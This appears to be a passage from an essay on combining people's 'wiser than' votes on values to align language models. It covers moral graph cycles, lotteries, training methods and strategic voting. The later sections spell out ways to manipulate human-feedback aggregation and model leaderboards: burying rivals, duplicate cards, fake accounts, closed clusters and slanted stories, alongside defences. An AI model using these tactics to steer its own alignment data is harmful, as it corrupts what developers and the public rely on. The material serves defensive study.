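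Changing the payoff function in the Nash game won't reliably correct the proportions. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise votes can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen set of proportions, even if the votes follow a Bradley–Terry model.

The fairness defence therefore supports some kind of lottery among evenly matched values, but gives little support to these weights. A developer who uses a lottery for moral advice should at least draw only once per user or conversation, so that the model doesn't change its values partway through a conversation. For a single serious question, it may be better for the model to explain the considerations behind A, B and C in one answer and leave the choice to the user.

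### Sharpening the context

Klingefjord and colleagues prefer to look for an explanation of the conflict before accepting it, because they think many conflicts are illusory. Sometimes one side has stated a slogan, and the interview uncovers a value behind it that doesn't clash with the other side's. Sometimes both values are sound but apply in different situations.

Their contexts are short descriptions, such as "When advising someone in distress", which a language model writes from the users' questions. One conversation can pass through several contexts. A user might begin by asking for advice and then start to panic, and a different value should then apply. Two values that seem to conflict for the same prompt can therefore both be right, one before the change and one after.

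A developer could invent a context to make any cycle disappear, so a context should predict new votes as well as give a plausible reason to choose differently. Suppose the developer suspects that the 11–9 vote for C over A combines two situations. C might get 70 percent of the votes in one and 40 percent in the other, an average of 55. The developer should write down that prediction, then put both versions of the story to new participants. About 42 votes on each version give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, while confirming a true majority of 55 percent takes 620 votes.

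The disappearance of the cycle would be much weaker evidence, because three comparisons decided by coin toss form no cycle three-quarters of the time. Even an imaginary distinction will therefore often seem to remove the cycle. The developer can also test a distinction that should not matter, such as the child's name in a story about homework. If the votes change as much as they did for the proposed context, the cause is probably noise or the way the stories were written.

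People who haven't seen the votes should also be able to use the distinction to sort new conversations into the two contexts, and they should mostly agree. Klingefjord and colleagues report that language models are already good at extracting moral contexts from a conversation. But the conversation may not include the relevant fact. A parent who writes that a child refuses to do homework may not mention whether the child is exhausted, bored or testing the rules. The contexts still differ in that case, but the model can't tell which one applies without asking the parent.

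Every split also reduces the evidence for each context. Dividing the 120 votes in the running example equally between two contexts would leave 10 votes per pair in each context, instead of 20. A developer should therefore split only where the distinction changes what the model ought to do.

### Balancing values and omissions

If both values apply in the same context, Klingefjord and colleagues look for a third value that each side can accept as wiser than its own. They take this idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls it a "more comprehensive value". It might specify when honesty should come before tact, or it might be something deeper that both sides were trying to protect.

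The earlier example of advising a friend shows how this can end a cycle. Each of the three values attended to only two of honesty, kindness and independence. A value that properly attends to all three leaves out nothing that the others included, so it is wiser than each of them under the strict definition. Besides listing the three concerns, its card has to help someone decide what to say when honesty would hurt the friend, because the old values led to different advice in that case.

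In the running example, a new value E would have to beat A, B and C, which takes 60 more judgments at 20 votes per pair. If E wins all three and also beats D, it is the Condorcet winner, and the cycle no longer affects the choice. But majority wins wouldn't show that the supporters of A, B and C accept E. A 12–8 win over A could come entirely from people who never liked A. The developer should check that most of A's supporters judge E wiser than A, and likewise for B and C.

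A vague value could pass this test because nobody objects to it. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise another public-input process for producing principles such as "The AI should always do the right thing". To rule this out, the developer can show people several answers to a hard prompt and ask which best follows E. If they can't agree, the card's wording has hidden a disagreement that whoever applies the card will have to settle.

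When Klingefjord and colleagues find neither a context nor a balancing value, they leave the conflict out of the graph, which happened about 4 percent of the time in their trial. The graph then does not rank the two values, and they call the result pluralistic because the model can use its discretion. But a model that has learned nothing new about a choice will follow tendencies from its earlier training, so its discretion is not neutral.

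### Separate models or a vote

For conflicts that nothing else resolves, they suggest training separate, personalised models or voting. Separate models work best when each group has a consistent ranking. Condorcet's three voters could each have a model that follows their first choice, so nobody would need to override anyone.

Deciding who gets which model is harder. Vote totals don't show which groups exist, and guesses about a user's values based on their age or religion would often be wrong. Letting users choose avoids guessing, but it only works for values that mainly affect the user. In the homework question, the parent would choose the model, but the choice would affect the child. Someone who wants help with a deceptive political campaign could also choose a model that provides it.

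That second case resembles the one that led Klingefjord and colleagues to propose shared values. They warn that a model that follows only its operator's wishes could run campaigns so persuasive that they damage public knowledge. Personalised models bring that problem back unless some shared values limit what every version will do. The running example would support such a limit, since D loses to A, B and C. Each group's model could follow any of those three, but not D.

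Where one shared answer is unavoidable, the remaining option is to vote, after fixing the voting rule and the set of eligible values. Klingefjord and colleagues' objection that voting ignores context and moral learning is weaker once the earlier steps have included a search for both.

### Getting the result into training

Klingefjord and colleagues describe two ways to train on a moral graph. In the first, software identifies the context of a conversation and retrieves the highest-ranked value for it. People or a language model then rate several answers by how well they follow that value, and the developer trains on the ratings. In the second, a model writes one answer for each value that applies. The developer pairs the answers, marks the answer based on the wiser value as better in each pair, and trains a reward model on these comparisons.

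The ways of handling a cycle fit these methods differently:

| Outcome | What the developer trains on |
|---|---|
| New contexts | Separate context labels, each with its own top value |
| Balancing value | The new card, retrieved wherever the old values conflicted |
| Omission | Pairs that put answers based on A, B and C above those based on D, with no pairs among the first three |
| Lottery | Answers based on A, B and C in a ratio of 4 to 2 to 8, or Nash learning from the vote shares |
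| Separate models | One set of ratings for each group, or for each value a user can choose |

A reward model can undo an omission or a lottery by accident. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a fully optimised model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × exp(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β sets how hard training pushes. If answers based on A, B and C have equal rewards, they keep the proportions they had before training. A model that already favoured A will go on favouring it, so the "discretion" that an omission allows belongs largely to the starting model.

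Small gaps in reward can instead make one kind of answer dominate after strong training. In the running example, B's fitted Bradley–Terry score leads A's by 0.16 and C's by 0.21, gaps too small to be reliable. Yet if the three kinds of answer start out equally likely and β is 20, B ends up as about 95 percent of answers. So a developer who wants to keep a mixture shouldn't then train strongly on fitted scores.

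The model can also use a moral graph without further training. Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-4 in a conversation about a child who didn't want to take his Ritalin. At each turn, software matched the context to the graph and retrieved a values card. The model then worked out which items on the card applied before it answered. With this method, a developer can add a new context or a balancing value immediately, or run a lottery by drawing a card at the start of each conversation.

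Most of this remains untested on values. In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues said they were fine-tuning a model on a larger moral graph but reported no results. Their institute's WiseLLama-8B learned from synthetic conversations, not from people's votes. Researchers have used Nash and Stackelberg methods more, but on colours and general chat. Huang and colleagues, for example, used self-play with a preference signal that started as a plain ranking and later included the cyclic part. Their best model won 44.75 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that corrects for answer length. Developers can therefore train models this way at a modest scale. To learn whether the methods handle moral cycles well, someone would have to train a model on real "wiser than" votes that contain a cycle, then ask the voters to judge its answers.

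## Guarding against strategic voting

Every rule so far treats the 120 answers in the running example as sincere. People who care which value a model follows may answer insincerely, and anyone who knows the rule can work out which false answers would help the value they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats collecting human feedback as a problem of incentives as well as statistics.

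### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if each person ranks the options, the rule always picks a single winner, and at least three options can win. In a dictatorship, one fixed person's favourite among the options that can win is always chosen.

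The theorem still applies when people compare pairs. If honest answers about pairs were always a person's best choice, a developer could collect rankings, work out how each person would answer, and use those answers to pick the winner. This would be a strategyproof rule for rankings, so it would have to be a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins. But someone who judges three fixed pairs can't reveal which of 85 values they favour, so no one can be the dictator. Therefore, if a rule always names one winner and any of the 85 values can win, someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by answering falsely.

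The theorem doesn't show that such situations are common, or that anyone would recognise one. It also has exceptions. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, so the problem arises only when a rule combines several arrows. If people place the options on a common line and prefer those nearer to themselves, choosing the median person's favourite is strategyproof too. Drawing a participant at random and following their first choice is also strategyproof, because a participant's answer matters only if they are drawn, and then a false one can only hurt them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies this method, called random dictatorship, as one way to align a model without rewarding misreports.

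These exceptions offer less protection in a values survey. They give people no reason to lie about what they want, but the survey asks what they judge wiser. A participant may think C wiser than A and still want the model to follow A, perhaps because A favours their church or party. That person has a reason to lie even in a simple vote between A and C.

### Two manipulations of the running example

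Suppose two people are in that position. If they answer dishonestly, C's 11–9 win over A becomes an 11–9 loss, which removes the cycle and makes A the Condorcet winner. But B still leads A on total wins, 37 to 36.

A's supporters can put A ahead of B on total wins without changing any comparison that involves A. *Burying* means placing a strong rival below a weak option to hurt the rival. B beat D by 19 to 1. If four of those 19 people instead say that D is wiser, B's total falls from 37 to 33 and D's rises from 16 to 20, so A leads with 34. The Bradley–Terry order changes in the same way. Under Rank Centrality, where B's lead over A was tiny, one such answer is enough to put A ahead. Rules that use only the winner of each pair give the same result as before, because B still beats D by 15 to 5.

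If all 19 people used burying, D would finish first with 35 wins, although it lost to both A and C.

This trick doesn't affect rules based on margins, but other kinds of burying work on some of them. Suppose four people who want C to win insincerely say that D is wiser than A. D then beats A by 13 to 7, a worse defeat than any of C's, so minimax switches from A to C. The Schulze method switches too, because the chain of wins from C to D to A is now stronger than the chain from A to B to C. Split Cycle leaves A and C tied. Ranked Pairs keeps A, since it locks in A over B and B over D before it reaches D's win over A.

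### Evidence from model leaderboards

Nobody seems to have tested such tactics on a values survey. The nearest evidence comes from public leaderboards such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which fit Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes on pairs of anonymous answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on just over 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. In one attack, the attacker voted for the favoured model whenever it appeared and otherwise voted for the worse of the two. With at most 10,000 added votes, this raised some models by 15 places and moved 15 models into the top five. A slower method, which recalculated the scores before each vote, raised models by up to 20 places. Rises of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

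Votes on other models matter because few comparisons include the model an attacker wants to promote. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at about 1 percent on a site with more than 190 models. An attacker who rigs only those comparisons may need over 10,000 interactions to raise the model by one place. Min and colleagues instead simulated rigging every new vote, on top of 1.7 million real ones, and found that hundreds of votes could raise a model's rank. They tested several defences, but none solved the problem.

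These results come from simulations on recorded votes, not attacks on a live leaderboard. A values survey may be easier to manipulate because it shows its values cards openly, whereas leaderboard attackers first have to work out which anonymous model wrote each answer. But leaderboards publish their standings all year round. If a survey reports only at the end, participants can't see that B leads A by three wins, so they would have to guess which card to bury.

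### Duplicates and fake participants

An attacker can also add values. Suppose A's supporters submit a duplicate of B that the software fails to merge. People vote on it as they did on the original, and split 10–10 between the original and the duplicate. A gains 14 wins against the duplicate, while B gains only 10. The totals become 48 for A and 47 for each version of B, so A wins. B's supporters would do better to submit copies of D, which B beats easily. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, ten copies of a well-chosen rival raised one model from 19th place to 4th.

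Copying one's own value can help for a different reason. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and that everyone votes honestly. Copies still help, because each one collects its own votes and so gets another chance to score high by luck. If three values are equally good, each has a 1 in 3 chance of coming first, but entering one of them twice raises its chance to 1 in 2. In simulations based on LMArena's scores, a single copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were larger where pairs had 30 votes or fewer, and pairs in the running example have 20.

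Adding fake participants is a more direct way to manipulate the result, and it works against every rule. Three extra votes for A turn its 9–11 loss to C into a 12–11 win. Fake participants can vote on this pair only if they are shown its story. Moral Graph Elicitation shows people stories close to the value they submitted, so someone who invents a card resembling A or C has a good chance of seeing it.

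Fake accounts could also build a closed cluster, a set of new cards whose arrows form a ring. Under PageRank, such a ring can outscore the top of an honest chain of the same length. If only the attacker's accounts see those stories, a few votes may be enough to create each arrow. The attacker doesn't fully control the result, because GPT-4 determines which values belong together and which way each story runs. But an attacker may need only one extra card. In the running example, where A, B and C tie under PageRank, adding a card that loses only to A puts A first.

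Ignoring cycles defeats the ring but creates another weakness. Suppose A had honestly beaten C by 11 to 9 and was the Condorcet winner. Two false answers would create the cycle, and if a developer then deleted the cycle's arrows, A's wins over B and C would be erased. With only the arrows from D left, A, B and C would tie under PageRank. A small group can therefore remove the winner by creating a cycle, even if it can't make its own value win.

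### Choosing the questions

Whoever picks the pairs can change the result without any dishonest votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the fewest extra comparisons that would change the top model in a ranking based on 57,477 LMArena votes. Nine were enough when the attacker chose the pairs but not the winners. The simulation assumed that the higher-scored model won each added comparison, but real voters might not always choose that model. The result still supports the earlier warning about the running example, where extra votes on A and B in unchanged proportions put A first under Bradley–Terry.

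Participants who choose which situation to discuss have some influence over which values win. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model from 33rd place to 18th by adding real comparisons from Hungarian prompts, which suited the model. In the American trial, participants picked one of three questions to discuss. If votes were pooled across contexts, a value's supporters could all choose the context where it does best. Picking winners separately for each context prevents this but leaves fewer votes in each.

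People can also manipulate the result through the wording of the stories. Participants can edit their cards until they are satisfied, and GPT-4 writes its stories from the cards, so a cleverly worded card may produce a flattering story. The developer can also slant the stories through the prompts. A slant that sways only one reader in ten would change two of the 20 answers comparing C with A, the same number as the manipulation that made A the Condorcet winner.

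Slanted stories and fake participants affect the votes themselves, so they threaten every rule. The other routes depend on the rule:

| Rule | Burying | Duplicates | Closed clusters | Choice of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Yes | Yes | Little, since each win inside the cluster is also a loss | Yes |
| Rank Centrality | Yes | Yes | Little, for the same reason | Yes |
| PageRank | Only if a majority changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
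| Top cycle, uncovered set | Only if a majority changes | No | No, since every pair needs a result | Missing pairs leave more possible winners |
| Minimax | Yes | Yes | No | Uneven vote counts can distort the margins |
| Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle, maximal lotteries | With some vote patterns | No, if copies get the same votes | No | Uneven vote counts can distort the margins |

### What strategyproof learning costs

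In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) try to remove labelers' incentive to lie. They model each labeler as having a weight for every feature of an answer. In one example with two labelers, the first cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Of the two possible answers, *a* scores 1/2 on both features, while *b* scores 3/4 on feature 1 and 0 on feature 2.

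A method that maximises average benefit picks *a*, which gives each labeler 1/2. But suppose the first labeler claims to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1. This lie cancels the second labeler's preference, so the method picks *b*, which gives the first labeler 3/4 and the second nothing. In the worst case, one dishonest labeler among many can make the results of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

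Preventing strategic voting completely can also greatly reduce the average benefit. Using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, every strategyproof method has cases in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or 0.2 percent with 500 labelers. The bound describes the worst case, such as a dictator whom everyone else opposes, so we can infer little from it about typical groups.

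Their compromise estimates each labeler's weights separately and takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five people give a feature weights of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. If one of the zeros becomes −1, the average falls but the median stays at 1. Because the weights are only estimates, some reward for lying remains. The bound on it shrinks with √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of answers per person. The loss in average benefit is at most on the order of

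√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the questions cover the possible answers. The second term grows with the number of people, so doubling the group takes four times as many answers from each person to keep that term the same. The guarantees also require that the model can combine the features freely, as if each had its own dial. With three stories per person, they say almost nothing about Moral Graph Elicitation.

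Another approach is to pay people for truthful answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) lists several such proposals, then develops a method that needs no payments. For a contested moral question, a payment would have to outweigh whatever a participant hopes to gain by steering the model.

### Margin of victory

Since some false answers will always benefit the people who give them, a developer needs to know how many it would take to change the result. Brill and colleagues define the *margin of victory* of a winning option as the smallest total weight of pairwise results that must be reversed so that it no longer wins. For a losing option, it is minus the smallest total weight that must be reversed to make it win. The weight of a pairwise result can be the number of answers that would have to change to reverse it, or the bribe needed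 to change them.

Earlier, when every reversal counted equally, A, B and C tied with a margin of one under the top cycle. If we instead count the answers that must change, the margins are 3 for A and 2 each for B and C. Changing three answers on B against C makes C the Condorcet winner and removes A, while changing two on C against A removes both B and C.

D loses to A by a margin of only 2. If two people switched from A to D, D would beat A, and because A beats B and B beats C, D would join the top cycle. Brill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general, since reversing a single result can bring any losing option into the top cycle. D would need four changed answers to be included under the uncovered set, and seven under Copeland's rule. Either of these is a better choice for a developer who wants to be sure of excluding D.

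The same idea applies to rules that name one winner:

| Rule | Current winner | Fewest changed answers that produce another winner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | B | 1 | B against D goes from 19–1 to 18–2 |
| Total wins | B | 2 | A against B goes from 14–6 to 16–4 |
| Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle | A | 2 | C against A goes from 11–9 to 13–7 |

Large data sets can be just as fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that deleting 2 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top model. In those two votes, the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results against weak options have a large effect on Bradley–Terry scores, which is also why burying works. In MT-bench, a smaller data set with carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the top model took 92 deletions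 out of 3,355 votes.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues could put a lower-ranked model ahead in the Chatbot Arena data by deleting five votes or reversing three. They found these changes with approximate searches, so fewer might be enough. Putting a lower-ranked model ahead by more than the statistical uncertainty took about 13 times as many changes, on average across their data sets. Much of the fragility therefore comes from declaring a winner between models that were nearly tied.

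A small margin means that a handful of people could have decided the result. It doesn't mean that an attack is likely or that the winner is wrong. An attacker would have to know the other votes and control the answers that would change the result, and random errors seldom fall on exactly those answers.

### What the moral graph study tested

Klingefjord and colleagues list robustness among their six criteria for an alignment target, and define a robust target as one that is hard for a resourceful third party to influence. Their evidence is narrower. They used a prompt to sort participants' opening remarks into not ideological, slightly ideological and very ideological, then compared how the groups answered a survey question about whether the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Participants whose opening remarks were ideological felt as well represented as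 the others.

This is encouraging evidence about well-meaning people who repeat a slogan, the only ideological participants the paper says it covers. But the question measures whether people felt represented, and a successful manipulator would presumably feel very well represented.

The main argument offered for robustness is that someone who has never lived by a value will find it hard to describe what they attend to when choosing by it. This difficulty may stop a crowd stirred up by a speech, but it is less likely to stop someone who uses a language model to invent a past choice and answer the chatbot's questions. A direct test would pay some participants to promote a chosen value, let them coordinate, and measure how far it rose in the ranking.

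### Defences and their costs

Identity checks make fake participants harder to create. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that leaderboards require logins and limit users' ability to view comparisons without voting, so that attackers can't skip to the pairs they want. But on a subject such as abortion, some people won't answer honestly, or at all, if their name is attached. A separate organisation could verify people and pass on only anonymous codes. Identity checks don't stop real people from coordinating, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that strategic votes spread across a group are hard to detect.

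Assigning pairs at random makes it harder to target a particular pair with false votes. If each account judged three random pairs out of 3,570, an attacker would need about 3,570 accounts to expect three votes on C against A. But honest votes would be spread just as thinly, and people would judge stories far from their own experience. Drawing from the 167 pairs in the triangle design described earlier is more practical. The attacker would need about 167 accounts, compared with perhaps three when the software matches stories to cards. The protection is weakest on a shortlist with only six pairs, where half the accounts would see C against A.

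Merging duplicates limits the gains from copies, but it requires a threshold for how similar two cards must be to count as duplicates. A strict threshold leaves copies in the pool, while a loose one combines values that people hold for different reasons. Hays and colleagues avoid having to detect copies by asking each company to rank its own models. No model can then score higher than one its company ranked above it. A company must therefore pick its best copy before the votes come in, so entering more copies doesn't give it more chances to score high by luck. Values have no such owners, but a developer who suspects that two cards are copies could likewise decide in advance which one counts.

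Caps on influence reduce the effect of any one person or comparison. A developer can give everyone the same number of votes and avoid giving a pair more weight because more people judged it. Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by models that do well head to head. The largest gain from inserting copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Such weights also change the ranking when nobody is cheating, so a developer should set them before the survey starts.

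Finally, the developer can publish how much corruption each result would survive. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate this with an imaginary bet. In a simple version, a gambler starts with one unit, multiplies it by 1.5 for every vote that supports the claim, and halves it for every vote against. If opinion were evenly split and all the votes were genuine, the gambler would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units.

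B's 19–1 win over D leaves the gambler with 1.5<sup>19</sup> × 0.5, or about 1,108 units, which is 55 times the threshold. Each forged vote can multiply the total by at most 1.5, and nine can multiply it by 38, so the claim holds with up to nine forged votes. Altering a real vote can triple the total, because the vote then multiplies it by 1.5 instead of halving it, so the claim holds with only up to three altered votes. A's 14–6 win over B leaves less than five units, so it gets no certificate, and neither do the other four results.

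On real Chatbot Arena votes, Khosravi and Huo certified comparisons between clearly separated models against up to about 2,000 forged votes, and the closest of the four pairs they show against about 200. The comparisons could withstand half as many altered votes. Publishing these numbers shows attackers which results are close, but the guarantee holds even if attackers watch every update, and a survey can wait until voting has closed to publish them. Collecting enough honest votes is the larger problem. If 55 percent of honest voters judge one value wiser, protecting the result against each additional forged vote takes about ten more honest votes.
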